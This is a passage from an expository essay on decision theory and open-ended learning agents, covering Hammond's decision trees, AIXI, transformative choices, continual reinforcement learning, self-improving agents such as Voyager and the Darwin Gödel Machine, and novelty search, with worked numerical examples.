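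An agent that enriches its tree only after a surprise will keep being surprised, so Hammond lets it include the possibility of surprise in its present tree. On any branch, the agent can insert an uncertain event after which things either continue as the tree shows or take a new course. It can't draw the new course in full, so it cuts the tree there and attaches a number, which Hammond calls a subjective evaluation. This number estimates the expected utility that backward induction would have found if the agent could have analysed the missing part. The agent then applies backward induction to the tree as usual.

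For example, suppose the owner can buy a machine that ties her to one supplier, which is worth 100 to her whatever happens. A standard machine is worth 95 if nothing new turns up. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance of some development that would affect only a standard machine, and gives her situation after it an evaluation of e. The standard machine is then worth

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × e = 76 + 0.2e,

so she should buy it if e is greater than 120. She does not need to know what the development would be.

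The investor's problem shows how the evaluation can take the form of a function. Suppose that future goods matter to her decision only through the best amount to save, b\*, and a number s that measures how much it hurts to miss that amount. If she saves b, her loss is s(b\* − b)²/2. She thinks it equally likely that new goods will make little difference, with b\* = 10 and s = 1, or a large one, with b\* = 20 and s = 3. If we ignore what saving costs her today, the amount that minimises her expected loss is

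E[s · b\*] / E[s] = (1 × 10 + 3 × 20) / (1 + 3) = 17.5.

This is more than the plain average of 15, because saving too little is worse in the case where she needs more. She hasn't listed any new goods, but she has assumed that their effects fit a quadratic formula, and she needs probabilities for its two unknown numbers.

Karni and Vierø's extra consequence, "none of the above", also gives a value to something the agent can't describe, but it is a possible result of a known act, whereas a single evaluation can also cover a situation with its own unknown actions. Their model also fixes its states beforehand. Hammond objects to any model that relies on a space of all conceivable states, because a theorist would have to be almost omniscient to write one down. In his trees, both new outcomes and new states can appear as the tree grows.

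When the owner decides, the two approaches are closer than this suggests, because both require a probability that something new will happen and a number for how good it would be. Hammond assumes, but does not prove, that no universal model exists, and his formal analysis covers only trees that stop growing after finitely many stages.

### What constrains the evaluations

The axioms require little more than that the owner use her evaluation consistently. Hammond's earlier argument for expected utility carries over to trees with cut-off points, but it works equally well whether her evaluation e is 50 or 500. Hammond accepts that full rationality would also require the evaluations to be justified, as it would for ordinary utilities and probabilities.

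The owner can partly justify a value for e without naming the new actions. If she could ignore the development and carry on as before, her situation after it would be worth at least 95. But she needs e to be above 120, and this lower bound doesn't show that it is. The bound also fails if the development could harm her, for example by making spare parts unavailable.

In chess, a computer can test its evaluations. Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of a position by simulating many games from it, with some randomness in the moves, and averaging the results. This works because the rules generate every continuation and each game has a definite result. The owner has no rules for generating future inventions, but she could look at past ones. If similar developments raised the value of standard machines by 30 on average, she might set e at 125, which makes the standard machine worth 101.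 Her conclusion depends on which past developments she counts as similar.

The same reasoning gives some support to caution about irreversible decisions. Hammond describes an agency that plans to deepen a village well and only later realises that this could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. He cites the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who argued in 1974 that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be reduced to reflect the options it removes. The agency can dig deeper later, but it may be unable to undo the damage from digging too deep.

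The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a general rule to take precautions gives governments no guidance once they look at all the risks. Leaving the well shallow may also have effects that nobody foresaw, such as disease in a drought. Putting numbers on both sides at least lets the agency compare them, although the numbers may be little more than guesses.

### The uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman has long argued that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. If he is right, this would support Hammond's assumption that no universal model exists. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) develop the argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* and draw a conclusion about AI. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term *affordances* for the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent.

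A screwdriver can tighten a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. The uses of an object depend on an agent's goals, its abilities and the other things around it. These keep changing, so no one can know all the uses beforehand.
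2. One use does not imply another. Knowing that an engine block holds down paper does not tell us that it cracks coconuts.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions from the categories and rules it starts with, so it can't find a use that they don't already imply.
4. General intelligence requires finding new uses. No algorithm can therefore be generally intelligent, whereas organisms can.

They accept that a planning program could work out how to crack the coconut if it knew that the block had hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They deny that this counts as discovering a new use, because the program's starting information already implied that use.

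They argue that giving the program a body doesn't help. A robot moving at random might bump into the block and register that it is hard, but it couldn't know that this was progress. They also argue that the designers of a deep learning system indirectly fix what it can find by choosing the data and the measure of success, even if nobody specifies the patterns. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, puts more weight on goals. He argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and that algorithms can't.

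### What a program cannot list

In one sense, a short program can list every use that someone could describe in words, by printing all one-character texts, then all two-character texts, and so on forever. Physical movements can be listed too. If a robot has 20 joints with 100 settings each and receives ten commands a second, it can move in 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ways in a minute. If its body can crack the coconut in that time, at least one of those movements will do it.

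These lists of texts and movements consist almost entirely of nonsense and useless motion. The claim that uses cannot be listed must therefore be about what the texts and movements accomplish, and it would have to mean that no program can pick out exactly the useful ones.

In computability theory, a set is computably enumerable if some program lists all its members and nothing else. The list can be in any order and may go on forever. The programs that eventually halt form such a set. A program can list them by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, printing the name of each program when it halts.

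No program can list exactly the programs that never halt. If one could, we could determine whether any given program halts by running the lister alongside one that lists the halting programs and waiting for the given program to appear on either list. Alan Turing proved this impossible in 1936. Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a program halts when given its own text as input. We could then write a program D that runs H on its input, then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "never halts". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

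A simple program can list all programs, but no program can list exactly those that never halt. The uses of a screwdriver might likewise be impossible to list even if every candidate use can be listed, but Roli and colleagues don't prove this. They say the number of uses is indefinite, which need not mean infinite. If we count only the uses that someone could describe in at most 1,000 words, there are finitely many, and some program lists exactly those by printing a stored table. We may not know which program does this, but that is a limit on our knowledge rather than on what can be computed.

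They compare their claim to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They write that we can always extend a formal model to include one more use, but that the process never ends. However, a program can carry out some endless processes, such as listing the whole numbers.

Even if no program could list all the uses of an object, a program could still find new ones. A robot can swing a coconut at various objects and check whether the coconut has opened without having a list of uses. Random search may be hopelessly slow, as with the useful text among 10⁵⁰⁰ others, but that is a reason to use better search methods, which crows and people also need. Nobody has a complete list of the uses of a screwdriver, and in a finite life a person will find only finitely many. Being unable to list them all therefore doesn't distinguish organisms from algorithms.

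Roli and colleagues could reply that a use found in this way is not really new, because the program and its inputs determined that it would be found. But on that definition no algorithm could find anything new, and neither could a crow if a computer could in principle simulate its brain and surroundings. Roli and colleagues deny that a computer could simulate everything organisms do, but the screwdriver example doesn't show that they are right. Their case then depends on the separate claim that only a self-maintaining organism has goals, and so has any reason to prefer one movement to another.

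Testing whether AI systems can suggest uses will not settle the dispute either. *CreativityBench* (2026) includes a prompt for six uses of one part of an object, one normal and five for increasingly serious emergencies, along with the conditions in which each would fail. A good answer would show that a system can connect properties to purposes, but Roli and colleagues could still say that the uses were implicit in its training data.

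### An agent that considers every program

Hutter's AIXI is an ambitious reply to the idea that agents need an open-ended model, because its model contains every computable environment from the start. At each step AIXI takes one of finitely many actions and receives one of finitely many percepts, each including a reward. An environment is a program that determines the next percept from the actions so far, and an n-bit program has weight 2⁻ⁿ.

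AIXI chooses an action as follows. It discards every program that would have produced different percepts from those it has received. For each policy it could follow over a fixed number of future steps, it then calculates

Σ 2^(−length of q) × (total reward that q would give the policy),

where the sum runs over the remaining programs q. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest total, and repeats the calculation after the next percept. A program that is three bits shorter than another starts with eight times its weight, but AIXI drops it permanently after one wrong prediction. Since there are finitely many actions and percepts and a fixed number of steps, some policy is always best.

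If the owner used AIXI, a repair invented next year would not require a new action. Her actions could be keystrokes, and she would order the repair by typing its name. AIXI's model contains every rule a computer could follow for what happens after any keystrokes, so it included programs in which typing that name leads to a repaired machine before anyone had invented the repair. Nobody had to list the repairs. If the world follows some computable rule, the model includes that rule. So an agent can in principle have a closed model and still face uses that nobody could name in advance.

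One drawback is that no computer can run AIXI. Some of the programs it uses to model environments never produce the next percept, and identifying them would require solving the halting problem. A computer can calculate lower bounds on the sums and keep improving them, but it can't in general determine how close they are to the true values, so it may never establish which of two actions is better. Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the calculation possible but removes some environments from the model. The calculation is also still enormous, since there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by comparing an agent only with programs that its hardware can run.

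AIXI is not computable, so no environment in its model contains an exact copy of it. The weights it gives to environments also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Two versions of AIXI could therefore evaluate the same unfamiliar action differently, and the owner would have to justify her choice of language to justify her evaluation.

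The fixed set of actions also has a basis in theory. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, start with an agent that will observe one symbol from a finite alphabet. A contract assigns a payoff, positive or negative, to each symbol. If the agent judges every contract and its judgments meet a few consistency conditions, it acts as if it gave each symbol a probability and accepted contracts with a positive expected value. For example, if it accepts a contract that pays 3 when a machine breaks and costs 1 when it doesn't, it acts as if the probability of a breakdown is at least ¼. The result extends to a finite series of decisions with finitely many actions at each step. They aim to apply the approach to all computable environments.

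An agent with a finite alphabet of actions can still do new things, just as someone with a 100-key keyboard can use it to order products that haven't been invented yet. But if she bought a robot arm that her keyboard couldn't control, someone would have to connect it to an unused combination of keys. The fixed reward is a more serious limit. AIXI can learn that an unfamiliar action brings more reward, but it can't come to value anything other than that reward.

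### When a new option changes the ranking

In 2006 the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described big decisions that transform the person who makes them. L. A. Paul later developed the idea of a *transformative experience*, such as having a child, emigrating or adopting a religion, which teaches someone what she could not have learned without it and changes her deepest preferences. Paul argues that standard decision models fail for such choices because the person can't know beforehand what the outcomes will be worth to her.

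Hammond replies that enlivened trees can include the results of such an experience. If the experience only teaches the person something, the tree gains new states or new probabilities. A change in her preferences is harder to include, because when his trees gain new outcomes, the old outcomes keep their utilities and their ranking stays the same. He suggests that economists might treat the person's character as another variable, but leaves most of the problem to philosophers.

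Suppose a woman now assigns a utility of 10 to life without children and 6 to life as a parent. If she had a child, those utilities would change to 4 and 12. Whichever life she chooses, she will prefer it to the other afterwards. The choice would be difficult even if she knew all four numbers, so the difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty about her future preferences.

She might take a weighted average of her present and future utilities. If her future self gets a weight of w, life as a parent is worth 6(1 − w) + 12w and life without children is worth 10(1 − w) + 4w, so she should have a child if w is above ⅓. But multiplying her future utilities by 10, to 120 and 40, would leave her future preferences the same, and then she should have a child if w is above 1/21. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not fix the units of either self's utilities, so she cannot use it to choose between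 these thresholds.

Someone deciding whether to have a child faces a harder problem than Odysseus did. Before he heard the Sirens he wanted to sail home, and he would want the same once he was out of earshot, so he had good reason to overrule the preference he would have in between. The prospective parent does not expect her preferences to change back. Other parents can tell her how likely she is to be glad that she had a child, but they judge by preferences that parenthood may have given them, and she is deciding whether to acquire those preferences.

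## Agents that never stop learning

Odysseus needed four decision trees for one voyage, and an agent that acts indefinitely may always need to revise its model. Some reinforcement learning researchers think the MDP is poorly suited to such an agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues complain that their field treats learning as the search for a solution, after which learning can stop. A program that learns Go, for example, plays a vast number of games until it plays well enough for its designers. The MDP encourages this view because every finite MDP has an optimal policy. Once the factory owner knows she should repair a worn machine, she has nothing more to learn about it.

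They would rather study learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving without reaching an end point. They quote a remark from the field's standard textbook that trying to maximise a quantity does not mean reaching its maximum. But they leave open how to judge an agent when there is no solution to compare it with.

### Agents that never settle

Suppose a gambler has two levers. The better one pays 1 with probability 0.8, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.2. After each pull there is a 0.01 chance that the levers swap roles, and she gets no signal when they do. If she always pulls the same lever, it will be the better one half the time, and she will earn 0.5 a pull on average. If she changes levers whenever she has lost three times in a row, she will earn about 0.76 a pull, close to the 0.8 she would earn if she always knew which lever was better.

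*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines this kind of problem. An agent here is a policy, which may choose actions at random. A *basis* is a set of agents that the designer treats as the available fixed ways of behaving, and a *learning rule* picks a member of the basis after each history. An agent settles if, after some history that could occur, it behaves like one member of the basis forever. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents settles.

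The lever problem meets this definition if the basis consists of "always left" and "always right", because settling on either lever would reduce the gambler's average to 0.5 from then on, and she can always do better than that.

Their experiment used ten small grid worlds with the same states and actions but different walls and rewards. At each step, the environment had a 0.001 chance of switching to another world. Two agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimated value for each action in each state and moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result. One agent always moved it 10% of the way, while the other gradually reduced this fraction to zero. The agent that kept learning earned more reward on average over 250 runs, which they call unsurprising.

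The definition depends heavily on the basis. Suppose we add a third member, the rule "pull whichever lever is more likely to be better, given all the results so far". A gambler who follows this rule now counts as settled, because she has always behaved like one member of the basis, although her behavior has not changed. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, one can always choose a new basis that stops a problem from being continual. They argue that practical limits usually determine the basis. For example, someone who builds a neural network of a certain size has a basis with one member for each setting of its weights, and training moves between them. This is a good reason for designers to use the definition, but whether an agent "never stops learning" still depends partly on how we describe it.

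### A world bigger than the agent

An agent may need to keep learning even if the world does not change. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's 2024 big world hypothesis is that the world is much more complex than anything an agent in it can represent. If so, the agent can't store a solution that works everywhere, and it should keep adjusting an approximate one to the part of the world it is in.

A walker's notebook has room for a single number, her estimate of the height of the ground. The first half of her route is at 100 metres and the second half is at 500. If she must choose one entry for the whole walk, 300 is a sensible compromise, but it is wrong by 200 metres everywhere. If she can rewrite the entry, she is wrong only briefly, when the height changes. Rewriting helps even though the ground itself never moves. With a larger notebook, she could write down both heights and where the route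 changes from one to the other, and then stop learning.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which giving the agent a larger memory never removes the limit, because the agent is part of its environment. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so a pattern could in principle be an agent. It would occupy only finitely many of the grid's cells, however large it was. The paper proves that such an agent faces a partially observable MDP with a countably infinite set of states.

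They also give the agent a goal, *interactivity*, which rewards behaviour that is complex but that the agent can predict from its past experience. In their experiments, they measure how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors compared with a copy that stops learning. This standard rewards learning, so an agent that stops learning does badly by it, but that doesn't show that every agent in such a world needs to learn for ever. An agent whose only goal was to keep one cell black might succeed with a fixed rule.

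Continuing to learn is also technically difficult. In these experiments, interactivity was hard to sustain with the usual nonlinear deep networks, while larger deep linear networks sustained more of it than smaller ones. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe a three-way trade-off between keeping old skills, learning new ones and staying within limits on memory and computation. A common measure of forgetting is how far an agent's score on an old task has fallen by the end of training. An agent that scored 0.9 just after learning the task and 0.6 at the end has a forgetting score of 0.3. In a big world, some forgetting is sensible. The walker has to erase 100 to write 500, and this does her no harm unless she turns back.

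### Regret in the situations an agent reaches

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose to replace four standard features of reinforcement learning:

| Usual approach | Their replacement |
|---|---|
| The environment is an MDP | The environment is a history process |
| The aim is a finished product, such as an optimal policy | The aim is good behaviour in response to experience |
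| The measure is the expected sum of rewards | The measure is hindsight rationality |
| Tests restart the agent in repeated episodes | Tests have no restarts and no obvious Markov state |

They argue that the usual features support one another. Someone who wants an optimal policy will choose a model that guarantees one exists, and then choose tests in which an agent can find it.

A history process gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history and action. Its states needn't recur, and the agent can't go back and try again. This suits real life, where nobody can return to the moment before she read a particular sentence. The agent sorts histories into a finite number of states, which may leave out relevant information. Its policies choose actions based on these states, and its learning rule σ chooses a policy after each history.

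A *deviation* φ is a systematic change to the policies that the learning rule chooses, such as replacing every one of them with "always pull right". To define the regret for not making this change, let

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴴrₜ₊ᴴ

be the discounted reward from time t up to a horizon H. The deviation regret over T steps is then

ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σ from t = 1 to T of ( E[Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ] − E[Gₜ | σ, hₜ] ).

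Here hₜ is the history the agent has reached at time t. The first expectation is what it would earn from there if it applied the deviation, and the second is what it would earn if it kept its own learning rule. The difference is its regret at that point, and ρ averages this regret over all the points it has reached. Discounting restarts at each t, so the situation at step 1,000 counts as much as the one at step 1. An agent is *hindsight rational* with respect to a set of deviations if, in every environment, its regret for each of them shrinks to zero as T grows.

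Suppose the left lever is better for four steps and the right one for the next six. Pulling a lever doesn't affect later payoffs, so we can set H to zero and compare one pull at a time. Always pulling left has an expected total of 4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.4, and always pulling right has 5.6.

| What the gambler does | Expected total | Regret for "always left" | Regret for "always right" |
|---|---|---|---|
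| Pulls left ten times | 4.4 | 0 | (5.6 − 4.4)/10 = 0.12 |
| Pulls left seven times, then right three times | 6.2 | −0.18 | −0.06 |

A negative regret means that she did better than she would have done with the deviation.

She can estimate these regrets from experience if she sometimes tries each lever. If she pulls the right lever at random a tenth of the time, she can count each reward from it ten times to estimate what she would have earned by always pulling it. A longer paper with the same title, *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025), takes the proposal further.

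The set of deviations determines how demanding the standard is. When the levers swap at random, each pays 0.5 in the long run, so a gambler who always pulls left has no lasting regret for not always pulling right, even though she has learned nothing. She fails the full definition only because it also covers other environments, such as one in which the right lever is always better. If we add the deviation "repeat the last lever after a win and change it after a loss", she has regret in this environment too. From the situations she reaches, that deviation would earn about 0.68 on the next pull, so her regret is about 0.18.

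Irreversible mistakes also have little effect on this measure in the long run. Suppose that on her first day the factory owner wrecks a machine that would have earned 10 a day forever. At γ = 0.9 her regret that day is 100, but from then on no policy could earn anything, so her regret on every later day is zero. After 10,000 days, her average regret is 0.01. *Policy regret* would instead compare her with an owner who had never wrecked the machine. Bowling and Elelimy avoid it because an agent has only one life and cannot observe what would have happened in another.

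They concede that deviation regret doesn't rank agents, because two agents reach different situations and their regrets in those situations aren't comparable. They think a partial ranking may be possible, and that leaderboards may still have to use expected discounted reward. Hindsight rationality changes what we compare an agent with, but it keeps much of the older framework, including how we value what happens to the agent. Actions and observations are still finite in number, and the agent's preferences still satisfy the axioms for a Markov reward over actions and observations.

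### Learning after deployment

Most trained systems stop learning when people start using them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that this is a mistake whenever the system still receives a trustworthy reward signal and the best policy is out of its reach. They give four reasons why its situation will keep changing:

- Its own actions affect the environment, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes.
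- Other things change too, such as seasons, markets and worn parts.
- The people in charge may change its goals.
- It will meet situations that never arose in training.

They exempt cases like a checkers program that plays a provably perfect game, since it has nothing left to gain.

Behdin and colleagues give the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update the model from users' responses every one and a half to two hours. The updated system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Another example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, where each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft credits a system that learns from these matches with over $30 million a year in extra revenue. These figures come from the companies themselves, and we can't infer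 from them how well the same systems would have done with, say, weekly retraining. Behdin and colleagues also simulated a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A fixed policy failed as the friction built up, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance.

Companies already retrain their models, which is itself a learning rule. Behdin and colleagues accept this, but object that people usually decide when to retrain, so the system learns only when someone notices a problem. Whether that is a drawback depends on how much harm mistakes can do. A person who approves each new version can test it first, while an agent that updates itself every two hours leaves less time for testing. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. These safeguards work for code suggestions, which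 a programmer can reject, but a fallback can't undo an irreversible action.

Such agents are also hard to test. Designers often choose an agent's settings by running it for its whole life, such as 200 million frames of a video game, and then report its results over the same frames. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice in *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, because an agent in the real world can't try out its whole life in advance. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Forager*, offer a lightweight test environment in which an agent sees only part of a large world. They note that most earlier experiments added hidden changes to a task and tested whether agents then lost the ability to learn.

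### A fixed policy that keeps learning

A defender of expected utility can accept all this and deny that it counts against MDPs. Like the owner who couldn't see whether her machine was worn, the gambler can use her belief as the state. Here, that belief is the probability p that the left lever is better. When the beliefs are about the transition probabilities or rewards, the model is called a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. The agent keeps learning under a fixed optimal policy, because the policy chooses actions based on the agent's current beliefs.

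For the levers, the policy is simple. A win on the left is exactly as good evidence for the left lever as a loss on the right, so both levers are equally informative and she should pull the one that is more likely to be better. After each result, she updates p to q by Bayes' rule and then allows for a swap:

new p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q).

She can therefore never be more than 99% sure of a lever. After a long series of wins on the left, p levels off at about 0.987. One loss reduces it to 0.94, a second to 0.79 and a third to 0.49, at which point she changes levers, even after years of winning.

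A second gambler is certain that the levers never swap. After 1,000 pulls of the better lever, she will have about 600 more wins than losses. If the levers then swap, she needs about another 1,000 pulls to cancel this evidence, and she will lose most of them. Both gamblers follow Bayes' rule and a fixed policy, but the second fails to adapt because she ruled out a swap from the start.

The same answer applies to history processes, since the state can be the agent's whole history, as it is in Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. An optimal policy can therefore be defined even if no situation ever recurs, at least with finitely many actions and a discount factor below 1. But Bowling and Elelimy rule out a best policy over the agent's own limited set of states.

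This defence requires a prior, the probabilities the agent starts with, and the agent may lack a suitable one in two ways. The first is that its prior may leave out what is really happening. Suppose the casino predicts each of the gambler's pulls and makes the other lever better. She will then earn only 0.2 a pull, even though one of the two levers would have averaged at least 0.5 if she had always pulled it. If her prior allows only for random swaps, no number of losses will lead her to suspect the casino. Some methods that choose partly at random come close to the average of the best single lever in the long run, whatever the casino does, which is the kind of guarantee Bowling and Elelimy want. But when the levers swap at random, the guaranteed average is only 0.5, whereas a gambler with the right prior earns at least 0.76.

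The agent may also have too little memory to store the prior. Its belief about one pair of levers is a single number, but for 100 pairs whose swaps depend on one another, exact beliefs would need a probability for each of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) studies agents with a limited number of memory states. If memory grows fast enough compared with the number of possibilities, the loss from limited memory shrinks to zero, and the best way to learn is almost Bayesian. Otherwise, however the agent updates, it almost never takes most of the actions, whatever the truth is, so ignoring most possibilities can be the best it can do.

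A defender can then fall back on bounded optimality and look for the best learning rule that the agent's hardware can run. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), for example, proposes that an agent minimise its average error over an infinite future, subject to a limit on its capacity. There can be a best program for revising the agent's beliefs even if those beliefs never settle. However, which program is best depends on the designer's assumptions about the environments, so the designer needs a prior even if the agent doesn't use one.

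### Agents that write their own skills

In all these problems, the basic actions stay the same. The 2023 definition allows infinitely many actions, as long as one can number them, but fixes the list before the agent starts. According to Pan and colleagues, the most general definition of continual reinforcement learning lets every part of the model change over time, including the action set. Benchmarks usually keep the states and actions fixed.

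Some systems add to their own skills. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft. It used the language model GPT-4 to choose a task, write a short program for it and correct that program after errors. Voyager stored each program that worked, along with a description, so that later programs could use it. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as the earlier methods it was compared with.

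Later systems rewrite themselves as well. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a programming agent that edits its own code, including its tools for viewing and changing files. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and can build on any of them, even one that isn't the best so far. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%. A variant that always built on its latest version did worse. Writing useful skills is still difficult. In SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark, instructions written by people raised agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points, while instructions the models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average.

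A stored skill of this kind combines actions the agent already had. If the agent could compare every possible sequence of actions, the skill would not raise the best value it could achieve. But the skill greatly shortens the agent's search. Suppose there are 20 basic actions, and making a tool takes ten of them in the right order. An agent choosing at random has about one chance in 10¹³ of making the tool in ten steps. Once the agent has stored the sequence as a skill, it is a 21st option, and the agent has one chance in 21 of choosing it.

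A large library makes random exploration slower. With 10,000 skills stored alongside 20 basic actions, the agent has a 1 in 10,020 chance of picking any given option at random. Finding a useful pair of basic actions now takes about 100 million tries on average, up from 400. The agent needs a good way to find the relevant skills, which is why Voyager's descriptions matter.

An MDP can represent all of this with a fixed action set, such as the keystrokes in the AIXI example. The library becomes part of the state, and writing a skill is a series of keystrokes that changes the library. Ignoring discounting, a skill that takes 30 minutes to write and saves two minutes per use is worth writing if the agent expects to use it more than 15 times. But the agent may have to estimate how often it will use the skill in tasks it can't yet describe. The explore action raised the same difficulty, since the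 agent had to know what a hidden action was worth to decide when to stop looking for it.

### Searching for novelty

An agent that can't predict which skills it will need might look for new ones. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this idea with simulated robots in mazes. They evolved the neural networks that controlled the robots by repeatedly copying and altering those whose robots were more successful. In one version, success meant finishing close to the exit. In the other, called *novelty search*, it meant finishing far from where other robots had finished, regardless of the distance to the exit.

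They ran each version 40 times on each of two mazes. In the easier maze, novelty search took about 18,000 trials on average to find a way out, and the search that aimed at the exit took about 56,000. In the harder one, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, the exit-directed search in three, and choosing robots at random in four. The harder maze has dead ends that bring a robot near the exit but leave it behind a wall. A robot that takes the right route has to move away from the exit first, so the exit-directed search gives it a worse score and discards it.

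This is strong evidence against using distance to the exit as a guide, but Lehman and Stanley still judged both methods by whether a robot got out. Their choice to measure novelty by where a robot finished also helped the search. If they had counted new patterns of wheel movements instead, a robot could have kept producing novel behaviour for ever while spinning on the spot. When they opened the outer wall, letting robots wander off in any direction, novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs, compared with two for the search that aimed at the exit. Novelty was useful when robots had few new places to go and most of those places helped them get closer to a way out.

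In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed a definition of *open-endedness* that makes novelty part of the standard itself. A system produces a series of artefacts, such as inventions or moves in a game, and an observer tries to predict them. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the artefact at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both

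- *novel*: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T);
- *learnable*: for any T, the error L(t, T) falls as t increases towards T.

Random noise on a television screen isn't open-ended, because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the next picture. A clock isn't either, because anyone who understands it can predict it arbitrarily far ahead.

But the gambler's levers do satisfy both conditions if an observer can see which lever is better at each step and tries to predict which will be better later. The observer's chance of being wrong is 1% one step ahead, about 9% ten steps ahead and 43% a hundred steps ahead. It keeps rising towards 50% for more distant steps without reaching it, and for any given future step it falls as the observer sees more. The levers therefore meet the conditions even though only two things ever happen. Hughes and colleagues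 leave it to the observer to choose a measure of error that reflects what is interesting. This seems unavoidable, but it makes the definition depend on a judgment of value, as a utility function does.

An agent could still want novelty for its own sake. Expected utility theory allows this, since its axioms restrict how preferences fit together, not what they are for. The traveller who never wants to visit the same place twice can assign higher utility to histories with more new places. Interactivity is likewise a number that an agent can try to maximise. Novelty is therefore an alternative to particular goals, such as reaching the exit, but not to maximising expected utility.

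Novelty is a poor choice for an agent's only goal. Anyone who cared only about novelty would prefer a factory whose machines kept breaking down in new and instructive ways to one that ran reliably. As a means, novelty is most useful when an agent can't tell which intermediate results will help, as in the harder maze. Someone still has to decide which differences count as new and when to stop exploring and use what the agent has found. Both decisions depend on what the discoveries are for.
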